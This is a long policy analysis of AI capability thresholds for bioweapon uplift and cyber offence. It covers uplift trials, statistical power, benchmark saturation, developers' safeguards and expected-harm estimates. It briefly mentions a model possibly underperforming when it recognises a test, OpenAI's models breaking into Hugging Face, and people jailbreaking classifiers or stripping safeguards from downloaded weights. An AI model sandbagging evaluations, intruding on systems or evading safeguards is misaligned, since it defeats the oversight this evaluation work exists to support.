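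For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the volunteers worked without guidance on five tasks that model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus. The researchers who assessed the results did not know which volunteers had used AI. The AI group could use the leading models of the time with the safety classifiers switched off. These included Claude Opus 4, the model that had led Anthropic to activate its safeguards.

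The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

Some results suggested that AI helped with parts of the work. At growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success at a typical task by about 1.4. The interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so this result is also compatible with no benefit.

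The other study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), took place entirely at computers. Its 57 novices worked on problems from eight sets of biology tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts scored 22.2%.

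Zhang and colleagues describe the overall result as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Accuracy rose about 3.4-fold. Only ten of the 57 people answered the six sets of short questions, including the VCT. They switched between working with and without AI, which controls for differences in ability, but ten people are a small sample of novices.

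| | People | Task | Without AI | With AI | Effect of AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8–10 per group | Write a plan | 25% | 63% with Opus 4 | Score × 2.53 (none given) |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Complete three laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | Success rate × 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Solve problems at a computer | About 5% | Over 17% | Odds × 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |

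All three studies used models from around mid-2025, so the age of the models does not explain the disagreement. Chance probably does not explain all of it either. AI multiplied novices' VCT scores by more than five, while the interval for the laboratory trial has an upper limit of 2.62, so Hong and colleagues would probably have seen an effect as large as the one on the VCT.

The most likely explanation is that the studies measured different parts of the work. A correct answer was enough to complete the computer tasks, but the laboratory volunteers also had to use their hands and eyes, and both groups of them named YouTube as their most helpful resource. AI often gave wrong information for one of the tasks, and a novice would struggle to notice. Tests such as the VCT also leave out the difficulty of knowing what to ask, because experts write the questions in precise technical language.

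One exception in the computer study fits this explanation. On a long virology exercise, people with AI scored 0.534 and people without it scored 0.582. Both groups had received the main scientific paper on the subject, so AI could not help by finding it. This result is weak evidence because the researchers accidentally omitted part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

If a project needs both knowledge and laboratory skill, a large improvement in knowledge may do little to raise the chance of finishing it, but only while laboratory skill remains the obstacle. Anterola and colleagues cite automated equipment and AI systems that guide people through laboratory work as signs that this obstacle is shrinking. They also consider the evidence too thin to support a numerical limit for biology.

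The laboratory trial could also have understated what a determined person can do. The volunteers had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never showed the models a picture of their work. On many of the computer tasks, models working alone outscored novices using the same models, so those novices were not getting the most out of them either. In other ways, the trial was easier than a real project, because the volunteers did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one process.

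### What "no significant difference" can support

Suppose Tarn, the imaginary AI company, adds this passage to its compliance file: "In a randomised trial, novices with AI did not do significantly better than novices without it. AI models therefore do not significantly help novices."

In the first sentence, "significantly" is a statistical term for a difference that chance alone would rarely produce, but in the second, as in Anthropic's threshold, it means that the help is large enough to matter. A small trial can easily miss help of that size.

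The chance that a trial will detect a real effect is called its *power*. Let *p* be the success rate without AI and *q* the rate with it. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*q* − *p*)²

If 5% of people succeed without AI and 20% succeed with it, the formula gives 72 people per group. A trial with about 75 people per group therefore has 80% power only if AI raises the success rate roughly fourfold. Detecting a rise to 15% with the same power would take about 140 people per group, and detecting a rise to 10% would take about 430. With 75 per group, a trial would detect a rise from 5% to 10% only about one time in five.

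Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed, and their trial was large enough to detect that difference. At the lower rates they observed, they estimated that a test looking only for an increase had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Tarn could still use the trial to support narrower claims. Only four of 77 people with AI succeeded, so a true success rate above about 13% is unlikely for similar people using the same models under the same conditions. The trial is also evidence against an increase of more than about 2.6 times. That is slightly below the 2.8 times that Anthropic had called acceptable, but Anthropic chose its figure for scores on written plans. Tarn would need to argue separately that the figure applies to laboratory work, where the same ratio could mean a very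 different amount of danger.

To rule out uplift properly, Tarn would have to decide in advance how much uplift is too much and then show that the whole confidence interval lies below that level. This requires a large trial when few people succeed. If 5% succeeded with or without AI, a trial would need about 620 people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling of the success rate. No company will put more than 1,200 people in a laboratory for eight weeks before each release. Researchers could get more information from fewer people by using easier tasks or recording each step, as Hong and colleagues did, but Tarn would then have to show how those smaller successes relate to making a weapon.

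The date of a trial matters as much as its size. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) mentions a 2023 experiment, similar to Anthropic's own trial of written plans, that found no significant difference between people with and without AI. By 2025 the better models gave a clear advantage. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared six months later. For a model released in late 2026, that trial mainly shows how hard the work was for novices using much weaker AI.

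An auditor should therefore ask Tarn to list the models, the volunteers' experience, the success rates and the intervals beside the phrase "no significant difference". Tarn would also struggle to argue that volunteers with four hours of AI training were as skilled as likely misusers, which the EU's code requires. In California, a large developer that published the passage without the intervals could face a claim that it had made a misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

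### When every leading model counts as dangerous

Precautionary classification avoids much of this difficulty. A company that treats its model as dangerous does not need a trial to prove the model safe, so a weak test can't give it false reassurance about the model's abilities. Erring on the side of caution also does less harm, since an unnecessary classifier inconveniences some biologists, while omitting a necessary one might help somebody start an epidemic. The EU's code supports this approach in its recitals, where signatories recognise the "important role" of the precautionary principle when scientific data do not permit a complete assessment.

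The 2025 decisions look right. The laboratory trial later suggested that the models of that time gave novices at most a modest advantage, but it did not rule out a doubling, and Anthropic could not have known the results in May 2025. If the company had waited for them, it would have delayed Opus 4 by nine months or released it with weaker protection.

If a company puts every leading model in the same class, a regulator can't use the class to tell which of them is more dangerous. The difficult judgement is then whether a model reaches the next threshold. Anthropic called its conclusion that Mythos 5 was below CB-2 "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models, and thought that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This is close to the wording of CB-2. The main difference is the scale of the damage, which under CB-2 must be far beyond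 that of COVID-19. An auditor should ask why doubt was enough to move Opus 4 into the higher class in 2025 but not Mythos 5 in 2026.

The evidence at this level is no better. In a trial of Claude Opus 4.5, the uplift was 1.97 times, just under the limit of two that Anthropic had set in advance. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. They warn that the samples were small, that Anthropic gave no uncertainty intervals, and that a model might underperform if it recognises a trial. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticises the assessment for depending on labour-intensive tests. Such tests are slow to repeat for each new model, and outsiders can't easily rerun them.

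Classifying a model as High as a precaution also leaves the company's legal position unclear, as in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, because a company that "treats" a model as High has not admitted that it is High. Companies could remove the doubt by stating in their frameworks that a precautionary classification carries the same duties as a confirmed one.

The largest change is that the safety case now depends on the safeguards. Anthropic's 2025 standard required them to be "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse, and "persistent" is as open to interpretation as "significantly". The EU's code gives an auditor more to check. The more a company relies on a safeguard to make a risk acceptable, the more thoroughly it must test that safeguard, including against people trying to break it. The company must also consider whether anyone has already bypassed the safeguard and whether it will become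 less effective.

Safeguards are easier to test than bioweapon uplift, because an expert can try to break a classifier without building anything dangerous. A regulator could require each company to report how many hours skilled testers needed to get around its safeguards, how useful the model remained once they had, and how quickly the company fixed the weakness. However, this is another rule-out test, so a month without a successful jailbreak would be weaker evidence that the safeguards work than a single jailbreak would be that they can fail.

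Evidence on safeguards is limited. In the computer study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of the novices with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. Only 11% of participants used Opus 4, however, so the figure mostly describes models without the ASL-3 classifiers. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. The company's monitoring evidently catches some users, but nobody knows how many it misses. Safeguards offer much less protection for models with freely downloadable weights, because users can remove them.

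Strong safeguards also severely restrict legitimate users. Anthropic explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because dangerous requests can look like ordinary research. It later reopened biology to users by rewriting the safeguards, not removing them, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*. That may have been a good compromise, but a capability threshold could not show whether it was safe, because the change was to the safeguards and not the model's abilities. A regulator would need to see how the new classifiers performed against people trying to misuse the model, compared with the old ones.

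## Cyber offence

Cyber attacks should be easier to test for than biological weapons. The whole attack happens on computers, so testers need no laboratory or volunteers, and they can usually see at once whether a model has broken in. But models have become too capable for one cyber test after another, sometimes within months, and laws often take longer than that to come into force.

### What counts as dangerous

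By February 2026, every member of the developers' industry body had published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The companies agree much less about where the danger begins. The table gives the main phrases from three of them, collected by Anterola and colleagues. A *zero-day exploit* is a working method of exploiting a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about. A *hardened* system is one secured against attack.

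| | Main wording | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" (2025) | "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets", or automating the discovery and use of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | What the model can do |
| OpenAI, "Critical" (2025) | Developing "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many hardened critical systems without human help, or carrying out "novel strategies" against hardened targets from a general goal | What the model can do |
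| Google DeepMind, "Cyber uplift level 1" (2025) | "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | How much harm the model would add |
| Anthropic (2025, dropped in 2026) | An ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", with the exact threshold "not clear at present" | Undecided |

A model's ability and the harm it would add can change separately. Suppose Tarn's model can find and exploit a flaw in a common pump controller. If the manufacturer fixes the flaw and every water company installs the fix, the model is as skilled as before but would add less harm. If Tarn then halves the model's price and more extortionists sign up, the added harm may rise again, although the model hasn't changed.

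Anthropic has made a similar point about Log4Shell, a famous software flaw. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the company said that a model able to find the flaw before its disclosure would have helped attackers greatly, but a model that finds it now gives them no extra help because ordinary scanners can already find it.

Anterola and colleagues note that the same model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's.

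The harm threshold also needs a baseline. The April revision of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the wording in the table and measures added harm against a world without generative AI. But when Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it can consider what other public models already do. It could conclude that a model has crossed the threshold but that releasing it would add little risk, because a rival's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards.

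Anthropic never settled its threshold for cyber offence, and it removed the category from its voluntary policy in February 2026. The thresholds in the July version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research. However, Anthropic's separate framework for complying with California's SB 53 sorts models into tiers for cyber offence. California's Attorney General would look at that framework first, so the omission from the better-known policy matters less in law than it seems to.

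OpenAI's separate compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, reuses the company's High and Critical levels as the top two of three tiers, but adds that a model in the middle tier gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". An auditor would have to decide whether this is an extra condition or only a description. Closely following the EU's code, the document defines cyber offence as enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", for instance by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" or "significantly increasing the potential impact". As with biological weapons, it gives no number for "significantly".

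### Short security puzzles

The cheapest tests are *capture-the-flag* puzzles, in which the solver finds a weakness in a small practice system and retrieves a hidden piece of text, called the flag. Scoring only requires checking whether the solver has the flag, so nobody has to judge the quality of an answer.

*Cybench* (2024) is a public set of 40 cybersecurity puzzles from professional-level competitions. It measures a puzzle's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. In August 2024 the best models, without hints, could solve only puzzles that had taken that team up to 11 minutes. The hardest puzzle had taken almost 25 hours.

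TakeOverBench, a site that tracks AI test scores, lists *Cybench* scores of 38% for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored 89% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100%, according to *Section 3*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Part of the jump from 55% to 89% may come from a different set-up, since Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 puzzles. But with a score of 100%, the test could clearly no longer measure improvement. AI World quotes Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6 as calling *Cybench* "no longer useful for tracking capability progression".

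Scores on OpenAI's own puzzles also rose, from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

Puzzles can also become outdated as a measure of uplift. The research organisation RAND gave people the leading chatbots of August 2025 and up to eight hours for its harder puzzles. Almost nobody solved those, and RAND found no significant benefit from AI. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same puzzles to Claude Code, a tool that lets a model run programs itself. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The tester needed no security knowledge and did little except deal with stalled programs.

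If a company had cited the human trial as evidence of low risk, that evidence would have been obsolete within about eight months. Results from the biology trials could stay valid for longer, because laboratory work still requires people to carry it out, whereas the model could take over the novice's part in the cyber puzzles.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a larger set of short tasks, some of which would take an expert up to 12 hours. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview solved 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

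By May 2026 the longest tasks in AISI's set had also become too easy. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview completed all six tasks of more than eight hours on every attempt, and that GPT-5.5 did so on five of the six, even though AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million *tokens* (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Without the limit, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate how long a task they could handle.

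A token limit keeps a test informative for longer and makes old and new models comparable, but it understates what an attacker could achieve by paying for more tokens.

### Simulated networks

A model that can complete each step of a cyberattack separately may still fail to connect them. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes The Last Ones, a simulated company network that AISI built to test whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and the goal is to take data from a protected internal database. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. It allows each run up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit for short tasks.

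In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts in May, and GPT-5.5 completed it in three. The newer version also completed AISI's other range, the industrial Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, while the April version had never completed it.

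Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison. If both versions of Mythos Preview had the same true success rate of 45%, their scores would still differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time. The success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer version was stronger. Because the two versions had the same name, an auditor who recorded only that name could attribute the April result to the May model.

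The networks contain no defenders, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but could not say how it would do against well-defended ones. This result is hard to use with OpenAI's threshold, because even a model that completed The Last Ones in all ten attempts would not have shown that it could attack "reasonably hardened targets".

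AISI wrote in April that undefended test networks would no longer be hard enough to tell the most capable models apart. By May it was developing new ranges and adding active defences to its tests. The range was nearly saturated as a way of ranking leading models, although six successes in ten left some room for improvement. It had already stopped being useful in April as evidence that a leading model cannot attack a weak network.

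### Real vulnerabilities

Testers can also ask a model to work on real software. In CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, a model has to reproduce known flaws. Mythos Preview succeeded on 83% at the first attempt, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6, so this test too has little room left to measure further improvement.

Tests in which a model searches for unknown software flaws have no maximum score. According to AI World, Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws in software that was in use, including one that was 27 years old. A model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody knew about, and the software's maker can confirm that the flaw is real. A confirmed discovery therefore gives an auditor about the strongest possible evidence of ability.

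A low count is much harder to interpret. Nobody knows how many flaws a piece of software contains, so a model that finds none may be weak or may have searched a well-written program. The count also depends on which programs the testers choose and how many tokens they pay for. Testers can't repeat the test on current software, because the maker fixes each flaw after learning about it. They could keep old copies of programs and score models on flaws discovered later, but descriptions of those flaws would eventually enter the training data of new models.

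This kind of test has not saturated and comes closest to OpenAI's Critical threshold. But that threshold requires exploits for "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI's framework does not specify how many.

Benchmarks can hide differences between models when scores are close to the maximum. GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on AISI's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6% (AISI's earlier figure was 73%), according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Epoch AI, a research group, argued that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. It said that scores on several benchmarks were too close to the maximum to show the difference, and that some testers had used an early, weaker version of the model. A regulator who compared only the benchmark scores would have missed this difference, which matters a great deal to attackers.

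### What the developers did

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to trusted cyber defenders, through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's voluntary policy no longer had a cyber threshold that could have required this restriction. The company did not use its classifiers to block the defenders' requests. It planned to block prohibited uses and most high-risk requests in later models for the general public, and in July it released Claude Fable 5 worldwide with cyber filters.

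By 30 April, anyone could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which AISI had found comparable to Mythos Preview (Willison, 2026). Anthropic was still withholding Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI's evidence suggests that it was the more dangerous model. But the public had to wait only about three weeks for a model that could also complete AISI's 32-step attack.

OpenAI had already said in December 2025 that it was planning as though each new model could reach High. When it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High, in February 2026, it began a trial programme of trusted access for cyber work, according to Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative*.

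Under its framework, OpenAI must reduce the risks of a High model before releasing it, but must have safeguards for a Critical model while still developing it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had assessed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

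OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. By 18 August it had also paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computation as the activity being monitored.

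These costly steps are the best evidence that a capability threshold can change what a company does. But the evidence does not isolate the threshold's effect, because OpenAI attributed the slowdown both to Astra's results and to the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's own models. Neither announcement included Astra's test scores, so outsiders could check whether OpenAI had kept its promises about a possibly Critical model, but not whether the model was near the threshold. If OpenAI had instead announced that Astra was safely below Critical, outsiders would have had no published results they could use to dispute it.

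### How long a test in a law would last

The dates above give a rough idea of how long a named test would have remained informative about leading models.

| Test | Starting date | Saturated or nearly so | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cybench* | August 2024 | February 2026 | 18 months |
| RAND's puzzles | August 2025, the date of the chatbots in the human trial | April 2026 | About 8 months |
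| AISI's 32-step range | 2026, when AISI published its paper on the range | April to May 2026 | Under 5 months |

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, the year *Cybench* appeared. If the Act had named *Cybench* as a test, the test would already have been saturated for six months when the Commission could first impose fines. Illinois passed its law in July 2026, and audits begin in January 2028. A test that was new when the law passed and lasted as long as *Cybench* would saturate just as audits began.

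Choosing much harder tasks helps less than one might expect. AISI measures the length of task, in expert working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. If that length doubles every *d* months, currently stands at *h*, and the longest task in a test has length *L*, models should reach the end of the test after about

*d* × log₂(*L*/*h*) months

AISI estimated that Sonnet 4.5 could handle tasks of 16 minutes. The longest task in AISI's set takes 12 hours, 45 times as long. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of task models could handle was doubling every eight months. At that rate, models would have reached the end of the set about 44 months after Sonnet 4.5's release. At the 4.7-month doubling time AISI estimated in February 2026, they would have taken about 26 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 reached the end of the set after about seven or eight months.

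The comparison is rough, because Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model of its time and AISI has few very long tasks. But it suggests that legislators could not have chosen a safe expiry date from the trend. Longer tasks are a poor remedy. Under the formula, making the longest task ten times as long would delay expiry by about 16 months at the February rate, and it would require finding experts willing to spend 120 hours on the task.

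A saturated test can still serve as a trigger for legal requirements. If a law required safeguards for any model that solved half of the tasks in *Cybench*, today's leading models would all need them, and smaller models would need them once they reached that score. But the test could not show which leading models needed stricter safeguards, and for those models it would add little to a simple compute threshold.

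### Naming a method instead

A law can specify a method for updating tests without specifying the tests themselves. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* does roughly this by requiring signatories to use state-of-the-art methods and review their frameworks every year. They must review a framework sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate, for instance because a model's abilities have changed materially.

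The duty to review sooner is essential because, at a doubling time of 4.7 months, the tasks a model can handle become nearly six times as long in a year. An annual review alone would leave a company using a very outdated test. But the company initially decides whether its framework has become inadequate, and it has an obvious reason to keep a test that its models still fail.

A law could reduce this conflict with a rule for retiring tests that an outsider can check. For example, a test could stop counting as evidence of low ability once any developer's model completes it in more than one attempt in ten. Under that rule, AISI's 32-step range would have been retired in April 2026, on the day AISI published Mythos Preview's three successes, and the regulator would not have needed to argue about the state of the art.

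The rule would also have to cover the period before a replacement is ready. In May AISI was still developing its harder tests, so retiring the range in April would have left a gap. A cautious law would treat leading models as above the threshold until a new test existed, much as OpenAI did with Astra. This would give developers a reason to pay for better tests, but a regulator or an institute such as AISI should choose which tests are used.

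Those tests will be more expensive and harder to standardise. Sperisen and colleagues argue that the tests should include active defenders, but note that the results would then depend on the defenders' skill. If Tarn's model failed against a strong security team and a rival's succeeded against a weak one, the scores would not show which model was more dangerous. A law that names a method would need to fix the defenders for each round of testing, as well as the tasks and the number of tokens.

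For cyber offence, it is better for a statute to name a method than a particular test. If a statute had named *Cybench*, companies would have known which test to expect, but the results would no longer have meant much. Companies can reasonably object that they need to know the rules before they train a model, but the regulator can meet this objection by announcing each new test a few months before it applies.

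### When other models catch up

A regulator can restrict one company's model while similar abilities spread elsewhere. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that models anyone can download trail the leading closed ones by six to seven months on cyber tasks (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). If that gap applied to Mythos Preview, a downloadable model would match it by October or November 2026. The real delay could be longer, because Mythos Preview may have been further ahead than the average closed model, and tests on which models already score near the maximum can understate the gap.

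Restrictions on a single developer's model therefore give defenders time, and their value depends on how defenders use it. Giving Mythos Preview to defenders first was a sensible use of the delay, because later, downloadable models can't exploit the flaws they fix. Restricting a model for six months without fixing any flaws would mostly postpone the harm. A recall under the EU's AI Act would not erase copies that people had already downloaded.

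A threshold on ability would still require Tarn to protect its model after a downloadable rival had caught up, even if the protection then prevented few attacks. A threshold on added harm, like Google's, would let Tarn relax its safeguards at that point, because releasing its own model would make little difference. That is reasonable for one company, but if every developer did the same, all their safeguards would become as weak as those on the least protected model. A regulator that accepts the argument should at least require the company to name the rival model and show, on the same tests, that the rival is equally capable.

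## Giving thresholds numbers an outsider can check

OpenAI defines dangerous cyber ability by what a model can do, and Google DeepMind by how much harm it would add, so a regulator can't tell which company has the stricter threshold. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues tried to replace these definitions with common minimums, measured in the same way for every developer, though a company could still set stricter ones for itself. Their cyber estimate depends heavily on their own assumptions. They gave no number for biological weapons, and a fairly simple limit for AI that speeds up AI research.

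### Expected harm

For misuse, Anterola and colleagues measure danger by *expected harm*, the average harm per year. For each type of attack, this is

attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

The harm a model adds is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it, summed over all types of attack.

Suppose that without AI, ten extortionists a year would try to shut off a city's water, each with a 2% chance of success, and that each success would cost $100 million. The expected harm would be 10 × 0.02 × $100 million, or $20 million a year. If Tarn's model attracted 20 more extortionists a year and raised everyone's chance to 6%, the expected harm would be 30 × 0.06 × $100 million, or $180 million a year. The model would therefore add $160 million a year in expected harm.

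Tarn's practice network provides only the 6% figure, and only if the network resembles a real water company's. Tarn would have to get the other figures from crime statistics, insurers or guesswork.

The added harm also depends on who can use the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply it by 1 if anyone can use the model online, and by 2 if anyone can download it, because users can then copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards. If Tarn sold only to customers whose identity it had checked, and this cut misuse to 1% of what public access would allow, the model would add $1.6 million in harm a year.

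### The cyber estimate

Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime would cost the world about $500 billion a year without AI, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide the total among ten types of attack, from mass phishing to national-scale sabotage, and estimate how much a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it.

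For ransomware attacks on large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI and $4 million of harm per success. They also assume that the model adds 10% more attempts and that 60% of these succeed, because Mythos Preview completed the AI Security Institute's 32-step practice attack in six of ten runs. The added harm is

50,000 × 0.10 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion a year

The total for all ten types is $67.9 billion.

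The 60% success rate is the figure most open to doubt, because the practice network has no defenders. Anterola and colleagues also calculate a success rate by multiplying estimates for each stage of an attack, and get 8.4%. They acknowledge the conflict but don't resolve it. Using 8.4% instead of 60% lowers the ransomware figure from $12 billion to $1.7 billion.

The total falls much less, to about $52 billion, because 73% of it comes from phishing, scams and other common crime. For those crimes, the number of extra attempts and the success rates are both assumptions. A model that failed the practice attack every time would still add about $49.9 billion by this method. The calculation therefore can't show which result on the practice attack should be the threshold.

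The calculation could also be too low because it counts only new attempts, which assumes that existing criminals would not use the model. If the success rate of the 50,000 existing ransomware attempts also rose from the assumed 50% to 60%, the model would add $32 billion through ransomware instead of $12 billion.

The next table shows the effect of the release multipliers.

| Who can use the model | Added harm per year | Range if cybercrime without AI costs $100 billion to $1 trillion |
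|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it | $135.8 billion | $27.2 billion to $271.6 billion |
| Anyone, online | $67.9 billion | $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, online with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9 billion to $78.7 billion |
| Approved customers | $0.32 billion | $0.06 billion to $0.63 billion |
| The developer's own staff | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare these figures with $1 billion, the property damage threshold in California's definition of catastrophic risk. The comparison is loose because the threshold applies to a single incident, while the table gives annual totals for mostly small crimes.

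Every estimate for public access is far above $1 billion, and every estimate for approved customers is below it. But the estimates for approved customers depend on multipliers that have no source. Anterola and colleagues assume that restricting access to approved customers would leave 0.9% of the harm from skilled criminal gangs. If 5% remained, because gangs set up front companies or took over customers' accounts, the central estimate would rise from $0.32 billion to about $1.05 billion. That change alone would reverse the conclusion that release to approved customers is acceptable.

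The method also leaves out the help that AI gives defenders. Anterola and colleagues calculate that even if AI defences cancelled all the added common crime, about $18 billion would remain for public access. That figure depends mostly on the disputed 60%.

### A minimum for cyber offence

Anterola and colleagues' proposed minimum would require stronger safeguards as soon as a model completes the 32-step attack once, with a limit of 100 million tokens, a fixed set-up and a number of runs declared in advance. This minimum is not based on the dollar estimate. They prefer "any success" to a figure such as 5%, which somebody would have to defend.

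To stop a single lucky run from deciding the matter, they would require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. This does not work, because with the Clopper–Pearson interval they chose, one success in any number of runs puts the lower end above zero. For one success in ten runs, it is about 0.25%.

False alarms may be tolerable, but ten runs can also miss a capable model. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten runs, compared with an 8% chance of failing all 50 if 50 are run. The number of runs therefore matters more than the interval. A similar rule on Tarn's practice network would have flagged Tarn's model, which stayed below Tarn's own threshold.

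An auditor with access to the model could check this minimum today by running the attack. Checking that restricted access makes a release safe is much harder. By the central estimate, the restrictions would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access to reduce the added harm to $1 billion. To check this, the auditor would need to know how often identity checks accept impostors, how often users evade monitoring or jailbreak the model, how many accounts criminals take over, and how well the company protects the weights. Anterola and colleagues call the 1.5% a target for audits and do not claim that any company has reached it.

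They also propose higher minimums for more dangerous abilities, since leading models have already passed the first minimum. One of these higher minimums would use CyberGym, which they describe as far from saturated, with a top score of about 20%, but Mythos Preview had already scored 83% on it.

### No number for biological weapons

Researchers can correct a bad estimate about cybercrime by counting attacks and losses, but they can't do this for sophisticated biological attacks. The number of attempts per year is effectively zero, nobody has observed how often a complete attack succeeds, and the harm per success is hypothetical. Anterola and colleagues therefore decline to propose a figure.

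They do describe how someone might eventually calculate one. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and multiply the chances of getting through each. Two of the stages, obtaining the material and delivering it, have several possible routes. If a stage had three independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success, an attacker who tried them all would get through about 27% of the time, so counting only one route would understate the risk.

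The threshold would then compare an attacker's chance of success with and without the model. Experts would estimate the model's effect on each stage, and their estimates would be combined in many simulations. A model might meet the threshold if it at least doubled the chance of success in more than one simulation in ten and helped with the stages that now stop most attackers. A better score on a knowledge test would not be enough, because lack of knowledge is no longer the main obstacle.

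An auditor would need a set of estimates made by the same method for every company, with the uncertainty at each stage and a record of who the experts were and what evidence they saw. No such set exists. A consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI is working on the problem in connection with the EU's AI Act. Even a good panel could only organise expert opinion, since there would still be no attacks to test its estimates against. Until such a set exists, a regulator is better off with the precautionary approach that Anthropic and OpenAI took than with an invented number.

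### The rate of AI progress

The concern about AI that automates AI research is that it would speed up the development of later models, leaving less time to prepare for every other danger. Because this kind of AI is not a weapon, there is no harm per success to calculate, so Anterola and colleagues looked for a limit that the three leading companies had already accepted in their own policies.

Anthropic's April 2026 policy set its threshold at two years' worth of normal progress in one year. OpenAI's 2025 framework refers to one model generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained "for several months". Google DeepMind refers only to progress "substantially accelerating".

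The first two both amount to an extra year of progress. A company moving at twice its old speed for a year makes two years of progress in one, and a company moving at five times its old speed for three months makes 15 months of progress in three. Anterola and colleagues propose the second as the common minimum, so progress would have to be at least five times faster than the earlier trend for at least three months.

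They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The rate for a new model is

(new model's score − earlier model's score) / time between them

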